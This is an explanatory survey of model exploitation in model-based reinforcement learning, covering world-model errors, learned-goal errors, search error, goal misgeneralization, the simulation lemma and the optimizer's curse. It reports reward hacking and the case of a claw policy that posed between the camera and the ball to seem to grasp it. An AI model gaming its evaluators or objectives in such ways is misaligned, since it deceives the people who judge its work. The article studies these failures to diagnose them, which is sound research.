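# Model exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning, and how to tell world-model errors from goal errors

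## Planning with a learned world model and a learned goal

In model-based reinforcement learning, a computer chooses actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, a simulated animal or a video game character, using a model that predicts how the environment will respond. In many current systems, the model is a neural network trained on recorded experience, and another learned function scores how good each predicted outcome is. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted outcomes score well.

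This arrangement has a well-known weakness called model exploitation. The search compares many candidate plans, and if the model overrates some of them, the search tends to choose those. An early example was an agent that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained inside a learned copy of the game VizDoom. A faulty scoring function causes a similar problem, because a harder search also finds more outcomes that score well but that nobody wanted.

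### The terms, for an arm and a cube

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard definitions. Suppose a robot arm must move a cube onto a marked square on a table. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next: the angles of the joints, how far the gripper is open, where the cube is and how fast it is moving. An *action* is the command for one time step, such as "two centimetres left, gripper closed". The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, when the gripper closes on the cube, the arm usually ends up holding it, but sometimes the cube slips. The *reward* is a number received at each step, in this case 1 when the cube arrives on the square and 0 otherwise.

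The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a cube that arrives after 10 steps adds about 0.35 to the return, and one that arrives after 20 steps adds about 0.12. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

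A real arm can't observe the state directly and has only a camera and its own joint sensors. Many systems therefore pass each picture through an encoder, a network that compresses it into a list of numbers called the *latent*, and do the rest of the work on latents. The *world model* is a learned approximation of the transition function that takes a latent and an action and predicts the next latent. It contains no information about which outcomes people want. That information comes from the *learned goal*, which may be a reward model fitted to past rewards or human judgements, or a distance to a goal image. To use a goal image, someone photographs the cube on the square, the encoder turns the photograph into a latent, and a predicted outcome scores well if its latent is close to that one.

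Moerland and colleagues use the term "model-based reinforcement learning" only for methods that also store a policy or value function for the whole state space. They put planners that use a learned model but store neither of these in a separate category. Many other authors use the term for both.

### Searching before every action

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent with no stored policy. PlaNet works out each action afresh with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM).

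In the cube task, a plan is a sequence of 12 actions, so the *horizon* is 12. The planner starts with a normal distribution (mean zero, variance one) for every number in every action, and samples 1,000 plans. For each plan, the world model predicts the sequence of latents that would follow, called a *rollout*, and the reward model scores each latent. Most of these plans move the arm aimlessly, but a few bring the gripper nearer the cube. The planner keeps the 100 plans with the highest total scores, refits the distributions to them, and samples 1,000 new plans from the narrower distributions. After ten rounds, it returns the mean of the first action. The *search budget* for one action is therefore 10,000 plans, or 120,000 predicted steps.

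During those ten rounds, the planner ranks plans only by their predicted scores and never checks a prediction against the real table. If the model wrongly predicts that a hard sideways knock will slide the cube onto the square, the planner ranks that plan high and samples more plans like it in the next round.

The arm then carries out the first action, takes a new picture, discards the rest of the plan and plans again. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains that fresh observations let the planner correct for the model's prediction errors. This correction comes only after the arm has acted, so it helps when the arm has drifted a centimetre off course but does little once the arm has knocked the cube to the floor.

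*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the same loop on real robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The researchers trained the action-conditioned part of the model on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and gave it goals as photographs. Planning took 16 seconds per movement with 800 candidates, ten rounds and a horizon of one action. Cosmos, a video-generating model they tried in the same role, took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. Over ten trials per task in each laboratory, the arm grasped a cup 65% of the time and a box 25%. It picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 65%, but for these longer tasks the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, so the planner did not have to work out the order of the stages. According to the researchers, longer horizons are difficult because prediction errors accumulate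 along a rollout and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with its length.

### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

A policy can also be trained inside a world model. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into arm movements. They record it running on the real robot and train a video-predicting world model on the recordings. Then they freeze the world model and let the policy act inside it. The policy generates a group of imagined rollouts from each starting scene, a separate reward model judges which succeeded, and the update makes the actions in the better rollouts more probable. In WoVR, the framework this system builds on, the improved policy is run on the real robot from time to time to collect a few more recordings, because its behaviour has by then moved away from the behaviour in the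 world model's training data.

Zhou and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. They warn that the world model can generate a video that looks right but is physically wrong. If the reward model classifies that video as a success, training reinforces the actions that produced it. Their remedies include starting short imagined rollouts from the beginning of each stage of a long task. On a real four-stage phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 30% to 75%, so imagined practice can help even when the model is imperfect.

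A planner replaces a bad plan the next time it replans, but a policy trained on false successes keeps the resulting errors in its weights after the world model is switched off. Some systems use a world model for both planning and policy training. *DexWAC* (2026) uses one to rank candidate actions for a robot hand and to train the policy on short rollouts. Both uses rely on a *critic*, another name for a learned value function.

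### Four parts that can be wrong

An error in the world model need not do any harm. A model that gets the cube's shadow wrong may still rank every plan correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitability in terms of how policies are ranked. Two transition functions, such as the true one and the learned one, are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite order, with J(π) > J(π′) under one and J(π′) > J(π) under the other, where J(π) is the expected return of π. Replacing the two transition functions with two reward functions, while keeping the dynamics fixed, gives the definition of reward hacking that the paper takes from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. Both definitions require only that such a pair exists, even if a given planner never comes across it.

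A *goal error* occurs when a learned goal ranks real outcomes differently from the intended goal, and it can occur even when no prediction is involved. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a dot that must pass from one room to another through a doorway. The researchers placed the dot at every permitted position, encoded the real image and measured its distance to the goal latent. Within 12 pixels of the goal, this distance ordered positions well, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against the true path length (1 would be a perfect match). Over the whole map, for the same start and goal, the correlation was −0.17. Some spots far from the goal scored much better than their surroundings, and in every failed episode the dot got stuck in such a region. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning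 with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) applies the same kind of check to a U-shaped maze, where the distance can favour a similar-looking position on the wrong side of a wall. A longer planning horizon might reveal that going around the wall leads to the goal, but it also gives the planner more sequences to search and the world model more steps in which to go wrong.

Planning can also fail because of a *search error*, a failure that another planner with the same world model, goal and search budget would have avoided. Hafner and colleagues isolated the effect of planner settings by running CEM on a simulated running animal with the true simulator and the true reward instead of learned ones. More candidates and more rounds tended to help. A horizon of 6 steps was too short, about 8 was best, and much longer horizons made the running worse because there were too many sequences to search.

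When the goal is also learned, it is harder to tell which component caused a failure. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a CEM planner the true dynamics without changing its goal measure or budget. It still failed in 139 episodes of a cube-moving task, and in 127 of those the logged sets of candidates contained no plan that reached the goal. The same was true of 86 of the 87 failures in a two-room task. They conclude that the search was the bottleneck. You et al., who study the same kind of world model on closely related tasks, blame the goal measure, partly because quadrupling the number of candidates raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points. The two findings may be compatible, because CEM samples each round around the best scorers of the previous one. A misleading goal measure can therefore draw samples away from, for example, the doorway in the two-room task before any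 good plan has been found. The final set of candidates then contains no good plans, so a failure caused by the goal measure looks like a failure of search.

### Why a value function belongs to neither side

A planner with a short horizon doesn't account for anything beyond it. The usual solution is a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward from a given state, which the planner adds at the end of each rollout. DexWAC's critic is an example, but PlaNet doesn't use a value function.

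The trouble for diagnosis is that value is a product of two things. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* writes the expected return of a policy as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, R is the reward, and F is the discounted number of times the policy visits that state and takes that action. R belongs to the goal. F depends on the transition function and on the policy.

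In the cube example, suppose the arm's grip holds half the time, and that when it holds, the cube arrives after 10 steps. The true value is 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.17, but a value network outputs 0.35. The error may come from the world model, if the network learned from imagined rollouts in which the grip never slips. It may instead come from the reward model, if the rollouts were accurate but a cube that slipped and landed beside the square at the same step received full reward. Both mistakes produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't identify which one occurred. The network may also be badly fitted, or fitted to an older policy.

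A value function can represent the dynamics and the reward separately. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents value as expected future features, which summarise the dynamics under a policy, multiplied by weights, which express the reward. If only the reward changes, only the weights need relearning. An ordinary value network stores only the product, so an error in its estimate could come from the goal, the dynamics or both.

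### Competent and incompetent failure

A second distinction, which applies across the four parts, is based on what the failure looks like. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) separate *capability misgeneralization*, where a policy acts incompetently in situations unlike its training, from *goal misgeneralization*, where it competently pursues an unintended goal. An arm that reaches beside the cube under unfamiliar lighting shows capability misgeneralization. If the square was always at the left edge of the table during training and someone then moves it to the middle, an arm that skillfully carries the cube to the left edge shows goal misgeneralization.

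In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world where an expert bot showed the way. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though the reward was one of its inputs. Following the wrong bot scored worse than getting stuck, because standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

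Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task, and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. They call their account of capability provisional. Langosco and colleagues, whose best-known experiment used the game CoinRun, give another definition. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls that definition semi-formal and points out that it makes goal-directedness precise but doesn't specify how low the reward must fall.

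Ngo and colleagues explain why the distinction matters in practice, using the example of a policy that plans with a learned transition model and scores its plans with a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would probably reduce incompetent failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions could make matters worse, because the policy "would then be planning more competently towards the wrong goal".

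In one real case, a policy trained on human judgements was supposed to grab a ball with a claw, but it learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. A planner whose reward model had the same bias would often miss the deceptive pose if its transition model were crude, and might sometimes grasp the ball on the way. With an accurate transition model, it would strike the pose every time. If an engineer responded to the failures by collecting more data on how the claw moves, the planner would fail more reliably.

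This argument is not based on a measurement, and it holds only if the bias is systematic and the planner can reach the biased outcomes. If the reward model ranks all reachable outcomes correctly, better predictions should help. I think this means nobody can choose the right repair before knowing whether the world model or the reward model is at fault.

Engineers faced this problem well before today's world models. Andrew Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, describe a helicopter controller that learned to fly in a simulator but performs much worse than a human pilot. The slides give a test for deciding whether to improve the simulator, the cost function or the learning algorithm. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, the test compares the controller's cost with the human pilot's. If the pilot's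 cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimise the cost function. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, the cost function does not describe good flying.

The test is sensible, but it requires two things that a learned planner may lack: someone who can recognise good flight in the simulator without relying on the cost function, and a pilot to compare with. It also stops at the first fault it finds, though a cube-moving arm can easily have both a wrong world model and a wrong goal. Finally, it treats the amount of search as fixed. Hafner and colleagues found that evaluating more plans tended to help when they used the true simulator and the true reward, but the test doesn't address which part is at fault when more search makes the results worse.

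## Reported cases of planners exploiting learned models

### Vanishing fireballs in VizDoom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a VizDoom scenario in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute of play). The task counts as solved if the agent averages above 750 over 100 consecutive attempts.

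An agent moved at random for 10,000 games. Recordings of these games were used to train an encoder, with latents of 64 numbers, and a world model that also predicted whether the agent would die. An evolutionary search then tuned a policy with only 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible inside the model. The policy did not play the real game during this training.

In early experiments, the search found a policy whose movements kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. Movement doesn't have these effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually reach states unlike those in the recordings, and that the model's predictions are wrong in those states. The policy also received the model's hidden state as an input, which they compare to letting a player see the game engine's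 internal memory.

To fix this, they made the model noisier. At each step, the world model outputs a mixture of several bell curves, which can represent different ways the scene might develop, such as a monster firing or holding fire. The rollout then samples the next latent from this mixture. A setting called the *temperature* (τ) controls how random the sample is. At a very low temperature, the rollout never samples from the curve in which a fireball forms. At a high temperature, imagined fireballs move unpredictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so it has more trouble finding a trick that works reliably.

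Policies were trained at five temperatures, and each was then run 100 times in the real game. The table gives average survival in time steps, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Temperature τ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
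| Random policy | none | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy survived almost the full minute in the model but did no better than random movement in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, it lasted longer in the real game than in the model and beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. At 1.30, the modeled game was so hard that the policy learned less.

The top row is a weaker example of exploitation than the disappearing fireballs. At τ = 0.1 the imagined monsters did not fire whatever the agent did, so a policy could score near the maximum without learning to dodge. The model was badly wrong, but the search didn't have to find the error. The fireballs' disappearance depended on how the agent moved, though Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often it happened. In both cases the error must be in the world model, because the score only counts time steps and the model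 itself predicted the deaths.

### Expected and obtained reward

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) ran the same CEM planner with learned models and with a perfect model, a comparison that the VizDoom experiment lacked. They used five simulated systems: a cart with a pole, a finger that spins an object, a cup that catches a ball on a string, a walking figure and a humanoid that has to stand. For each system, they trained networks on 500 recorded episodes and used the true simulator as the perfect model. The reward formula and planner settings stayed the same, so any difference came from the dynamics.

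At each time step, the researchers subtracted the reward the planner obtained from the reward it had predicted. With the true simulator, the planner rarely overestimated its reward. With the learned model it often overestimated, and for the humanoid it did so at almost every step. The search had found actions that the model predicted would let the humanoid float in midair. In the other four systems, the most common difference was zero, and the planner earned only slightly less reward than it did with the true simulator.

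The ball and cup task shows that a model's error can stay hidden until a planner optimises against the model. The planner often tried to pull the ball into the cup through its solid bottom. The model had learned about this collision, since the ball and cup collided correctly when the researchers ran it on action sequences that no planner had optimised against it. The ball passed through the cup only on sequences that the planner's search had found.

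This is one reason average prediction error was a poor guide to how well a model would work for planning. For the ball and cup, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward, although its error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. Lutter and colleagues also concluded that ensembles, which they used throughout these comparisons, were not enough to prevent exploitation.

### A missed grasp that the model counted as a grasp

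The two cases above involved searching over many policies or plans. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found exploitation in a planner that searches very little when it acts. Their planner, RP1, is a neural network that starts with a plan of all zeros and revises it eight times. Before each revision, the world model predicts where the current plan leads, and a critic scores that outcome. The network receives the score and the direction in which small changes to the actions would improve it. RP1 needs 9 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the CEM planner in the same tests. However, it was trained by improving plans inside a frozen world model, so it could learn to exploit the model's errors before it controlled the arm.

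A simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a goal position. In the failed episodes, the researchers found grasps that had missed the cube. The world model, LeWorldModel, had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The researchers argue that a better search cannot fix such an error.

They corrected the model instead, starting by running the trained planners for 3,600 new episodes, half with goals 25 steps away and half with goals 100 steps away. They mixed the recordings equally with the original expert data, trained the world model a little further on the mixture, and retrained the planner. This is a standard repair. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a review of work on robots, recommends collecting more real data and retraining whenever a planner exploits an inaccurate model.

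Sommer and Schilling tested the repair on two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, with goals 25 steps away. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these episodes, so they also report a rescaled score, where 0 means no better than doing nothing and 100 means perfect success.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled before | Rescaled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
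| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

The result for LeWorldModel is weak evidence. The researchers tested each trained planner on 150 episodes and reported the median of six planners, so a gain of 2.3 percentage points amounts to three or four episodes. LeWorldModel is also the model where they had seen the false grasps, which they say became much less common after retraining, but they give no count. PLDM improved more, but they don't describe what errors it had been making.

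A second round of retraining didn't always help. The researchers kept whichever round did better on separate validation tasks, which was the second for PLDM but the first for LeWorldModel. They say that retraining reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it, and that they can't yet predict when it will return.

### Cases where the gap was small or had another explanation

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for exploitation and found little sign of it. Their planner takes five action sequences from a stored policy and adjusts each one once, in the direction the world model predicts will raise the return. It acts on the best sequence and replans at every step, as PlaNet does. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on Acrobot Swingup, where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, in tests of three training runs with ten episodes each.

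They suggest this is because the planner doesn't look far enough ahead for errors to build up, and because replanning at every step may compensate for inaccuracies in the model. Another reason they suggest elsewhere in the paper is that the planned actions stay close to those of the stored policy, so the planner is less likely to query the model about unfamiliar situations.

All three reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the gap again with a longer horizon or without replanning. The first two aren't sufficient in general, because the humanoid planner that Lutter and colleagues tested looked only half a second ahead and replanned 50 times a second, and still found the floating body. The third may matter more, because that planner had no stored policy to keep it near familiar actions.

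Spieler and Behnke warn that models of other environments may be less accurate. On Dog Run, a much harder task, they found that the value estimates of TD-MPC2, one of the agents they built on, were too high early in training and too low by the end.

Predicted returns can also exceed actual returns without exploitation. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated task with safety limits. At a horizon of 10 steps, the predicted return was too high for every planner, by between 2.05 and 2.19 points. If the planners had been exploiting the model's errors, the gap should have varied more, because some planners would have found those errors more effectively than others. The paper instead attributes the gap to the value function, which was deliberately fitted towards the better outcomes in the training data. At horizons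 of 20 and 30 steps, the gap was largest for the plain gradient-based planner, but only slightly.

### Where the term came from

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* that policy optimisation "tends to exploit regions where insufficient data is available". They noted that work going back to 1997 had called this problem "model bias".

The older name describes a property of the model, while the newer one describes what optimisation does with it. Kurutach and colleagues explain that this matters because ordinary overfitting checks can show that a model is accurate on data like its training data, but the optimiser moves towards regions where data is scarce.

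The term "model exploitation" has no single origin, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. The paper finds the verb "exploit" in a 1996 article on control by Jeff Schneider, and dates the full phrase to after the work of Ha and Schmidhuber and the 2019 paper *When to Trust Your Model*, by Janner, Fu and colleagues. Janner and colleagues described the result of exploitation as a large gap between a policy's predicted returns and its returns under the true dynamics. The 2020 tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* had a section headed "Model Exploitation and Distribution Shift".

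### How common it is, and which part is at fault

A single case can show that a plan did worse than the model predicted, but not how often this happens, because researchers tend to write up the failures they notice.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, come closer to measuring how often planners exploit learned models. They ran planners on published world models and carried out the current plan after every round of search. On Wall, another version of the dot-and-doorway task, CEM's plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

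They then counted the problems that a planner had solved in some round but failed with its final plan. For CEM on Wall, these made up 52% of the problems it had ever solved. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the share ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven combinations and no more than 8% in the other six.

These figures come from simulated benchmarks and from single searches without replanning, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in robots in use. When Tian and colleagues stopped each search after ten rounds and let the planner make a second plan, CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems, so a benchmark that reported only this result would hide the failures.

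A fault in the training data caused the Wall failures. In the recorded images, the dot moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels showed it moving one. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action would move the dot. The search exploited this error with actions that were too large. The model's error on validation data looked normal, and nothing in the failed plans showed that the labels were at fault.

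Tian and colleagues confirmed the cause by training the model further on corrected labels, which raised success from 39% to 82%. With the same extra training on the original labels, the success rate was only 42% on a subset of 50 problems, so extra training alone could not explain the improvement.

A faulty goal can produce much the same pattern. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that used a scoring function learned from preferences between behaviours. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except window opening. On a drawer task, the learned score of what the robot actually did rose sharply while the true return fell. With a perfect scoring function, harder search maintained or improved the return on all but one task. A rising score with a falling true return could therefore come from a bad world model, as on Wall, or from a bad learned goal, as on the drawer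 task.

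## Why error grows with horizon and search

A plan's predicted return can diverge from its real return through two mechanisms. A longer horizon gives prediction errors more steps to accumulate, and a larger search budget gives the planner more scoring errors to choose among. The two often occur together but follow different mathematics. Selection among errors works the same way whether the world model or the goal is wrong.

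### How errors build up over the horizon

The standard result about the horizon is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It bounds how much a policy's expected return can differ between a real environment and a model of it.

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. In every state, whatever the agent does, the world model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states, and the learned reward is off by at most r. The discount factor γ fixes the *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This is also the largest possible return, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to h. In these symbols, the lemma as Lobel and Parr (2024) state it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* becomes

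error in return ≤ r·h + δ·h·(h − 1).

The second term grows roughly with the square of the horizon, for the following reasons:

1. At a single time step, the model sends at most δ of the probability to the wrong states.
2. A wrong state can change everything that follows. The future return from any state lies between 0 and h, and it starts one step later, so one such mistake changes the return by at most γ·δ·h.
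3. The model can repeat the mistake at every step. Later mistakes count for less because of the discount, and the discounted steps add up to h. The total is γ·δ·h², which equals δ·h·(h − 1).

The reward term grows linearly with the horizon, because a wrong reward at one step doesn't change where the arm goes next. Doubling a long horizon therefore doubles the upper bound on the effect of reward error and roughly quadruples the bound for world-model error. Lengthening the horizon and watching how fast the gap grows isn't a reliable way to tell the two apart, because real errors can grow in almost any way below these bounds. For example, a learned goal could be accurate near the start and badly wrong in states that only a long plan reaches.

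The ceiling is also much too high for long horizons. The third step adds another δ of misplaced probability at every time step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and predicted state distributions overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of this overlap remains after each time step. With δ = 0.01, at least 37% is left after 100 time steps, whereas adding up the errors would leave nothing. If the reward is correct, their bound is h − h/(1 + δ(h − 1)). The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.01.

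| Effective horizon (and largest possible return) | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr prove that this upper bound cannot be lowered, using an example in which the agent stays in a rewarded state forever in one environment but leaves it with a small probability at each step in the other. For instance, suppose a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for every step in which it holds a cube. If the modelled grip never fails but the real one fails permanently with probability 0.01 per step, then with γ = 0.99 the predicted return is 100 and the real return is about 50.

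A planner picks the policy with the highest predicted return in the model, rather than evaluating a fixed one. The chosen policy's true return can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the best policy's return by the full bound and overestimate the chosen policy's by the same amount.

The lemma also treats all one-step errors of the same size alike, though their effects on later predictions can differ greatly. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows this with a game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a small bullseye that moves back and forth. The agent loses 1 point for each bullet, earns 10 for a hit, and earns 10 more if the hit is in line with the bullseye. The model predicts each picture from the previous one alone, so when a bullseye is in the middle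 of its path, the model has no way to determine which way it is moving. Misplacing the bullseye should lose the agent only a few bonus points, but it also produces a picture unlike any in the real game. The next prediction starts from that picture and is worse, and after a few steps whole targets disappear from the rollout.

Talvitie then describes a second model that makes the same one-step errors on real pictures but recovers when given a flawed picture. This model is useful for planning, while the first is almost useless. One way to get such a model is to train it to predict the real next picture from its own flawed predictions. This can backfire if the environment is random. If a fair coin lands heads in reality but tails in the rollout, the training penalises even a perfect model.

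### When a shorter horizon is better

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies planning with a model fitted to little data. It distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the task and defines a policy's true value, from the planning discount factor, which the planner uses and which can be lower.

Their bound on the lost return has two parts. The first is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which falls to zero as the planning discount rises to the evaluation discount. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It has the square of the planning horizon as a factor, so it rises with the planning discount, and it shrinks as the amount of data grows. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate planning discount, and the best planning discount rises with the amount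 of data.

The second part also depends on the number of policies that would be best under some transition function. At a planning discount of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so a single policy is best whatever the dynamics are (barring ties). As the discount rises, the number grows, and noise in the data can make any of these policies look best. In a problem with ten states and two actions, it rises from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies if some states offer better rewards than others. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a more flexible model fits the noise in a small sample.

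They tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems of this size, with an evaluation discount of 0.99. For each problem, they simulated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. They fitted a model to each data set and computed the model's best policy at each of eleven planning discounts. On average, the best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but it was no higher than about 0.65 even with the most data. That is an effective horizon of about three steps, compared with 100 for the task.

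These problems probably favour short horizons, because each action leads at random to one of five of the ten states and its influence fades quickly. By contrast, in a task that gives reward only when a cube reaches a square, a three-step plan scores zero if the cube is ten steps away. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning discount by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and checking the resulting policy against the rest. In their tests this performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every data size, although they warn that a small validation set gives a biased estimate of a policy's value.

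Because they computed every policy exactly, search error can't explain why the shorter horizon did better, but it can explain similar results in other experiments. Hafner and colleagues found that a horizon of about 8 steps worked best for a simulated running animal when planning with the true simulator. Jiang and colleagues also found that an intermediate depth was best for a tree-search planner with an accurate simulator. So if a planner improves when its horizon is cut, the cause may be errors in the world model, or the search may have had too many sequences to cover at the longer horizon.

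### How search selects errors

Choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome can make the prediction for that plan too optimistic, even over a short horizon. Suppose a planner compares N plans, all of which would really leave the cube 20 cm from the square. Each predicted distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The planner picks the plan with the smallest predicted distance. Since the plans are equally good, this is the plan whose error lowered the prediction most. Its prediction is therefore too optimistic, even though the predictions are right on average.

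In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the expected overestimate is their standard deviation multiplied by the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate that largest draw by (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴. For the cube, this gives:

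| Plans compared | Overestimate in standard deviations | Predicted distance of the chosen plan | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 cm | 20 cm |
| 100 | 2.50 | 15.0 cm | 20 cm |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.5 cm | 20 cm |

Each tenfold increase in search adds less than the one before, but the overestimate keeps growing.

Nothing in this calculation depends on where the error comes from. For any plan, the total error in the score is the sum of two differences:

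- **World-model part:** the learned goal's score for the predicted outcome, minus its score for the real outcome. This is zero if the prediction is correct.
- **Goal part:** the learned goal's score for the real outcome, minus the intended goal's score for the same outcome. This is zero if the learned goal is correct.

The planner ranks plans by the total. If the world-model part has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the goal part is zero, the best of 1,000 plans looks 6.5 cm too good. The same is true if the goal part has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the world-model part is zero. It is also true if the two parts are independent, with standard deviations of 1.2 cm and 1.6 cm, because the total still has a standard deviation of 2 cm (1.2² + 1.6² = 2²).

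All three planners produce identical tables, so a plot of the gap against the search budget can't show an engineer which planner they have. In the mixed case, an average of 36% of the overestimate comes from the world model and 64% from the goal, but finding this split requires measuring one of the two parts separately.

### What the numbers assume

Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen plan's score is, on average, at least as high as its real value, assuming only that each plan's estimate is right on average. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, and its real value is no higher than that plan's. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best plan's, which averages zero. The size of the overestimate depends on other conditions as well.

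The expected overestimate is largest when the options' true values are equal. For three options, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put it at 0.85 standard deviations in that case. It falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, and to 0.07 when they differ by three, because the truly best option is then chosen 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two cases because of a simulation error.

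The table also assumes independent errors. If a badly calibrated camera makes every outcome look 2 cm better, no plan gains an advantage over the others. If the errors of every pair of plans have a correlation of 0.75, selection adds half the overestimate shown in the table. CEM's later candidates resemble each other and share many of their errors, so PlaNet's 10,000 candidates per action are not independent draws. But CEM also moves its candidates towards high-scoring regions, where it may find larger errors than random sampling would.

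The third assumption is that the errors have thin tails. If they are Gaussian, the model overestimates only about one plan in 30,000 by more than four standard deviations. But a learned model can be accurate almost everywhere and wildly wrong in a few places. Suppose it wrongly predicts, for one plan in 1,000, that the cube jumps onto the square. The planner will choose such a plan whenever its search includes one. That happens 1% of the time in a search over 10 random plans, about 10% of the time with 100 plans, and 63% with 1,000. With 10,000 plans it is almost certain, so an engineer who tested only small searches could easily miss the problem. The floating humanoid and the vanishing fireballs look more like this kind of error than like Gaussian noise.

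The Gaussian example also doesn't explain why more search made the real results worse on Wall, since the real distance in the table stays at 20 cm. If the true values of the plans varied as much as the errors, half of the chosen plan's predicted advantage would be real, and more search would help. For the real return to fall, the largest overestimates must belong mainly to plans that do badly. That could easily happen with an arm, because violent movements are rare in the training data and likely to knock the cube off the table. It could also happen with a learned goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the true reward first rises along with the imperfect one and then suddenly collapses.

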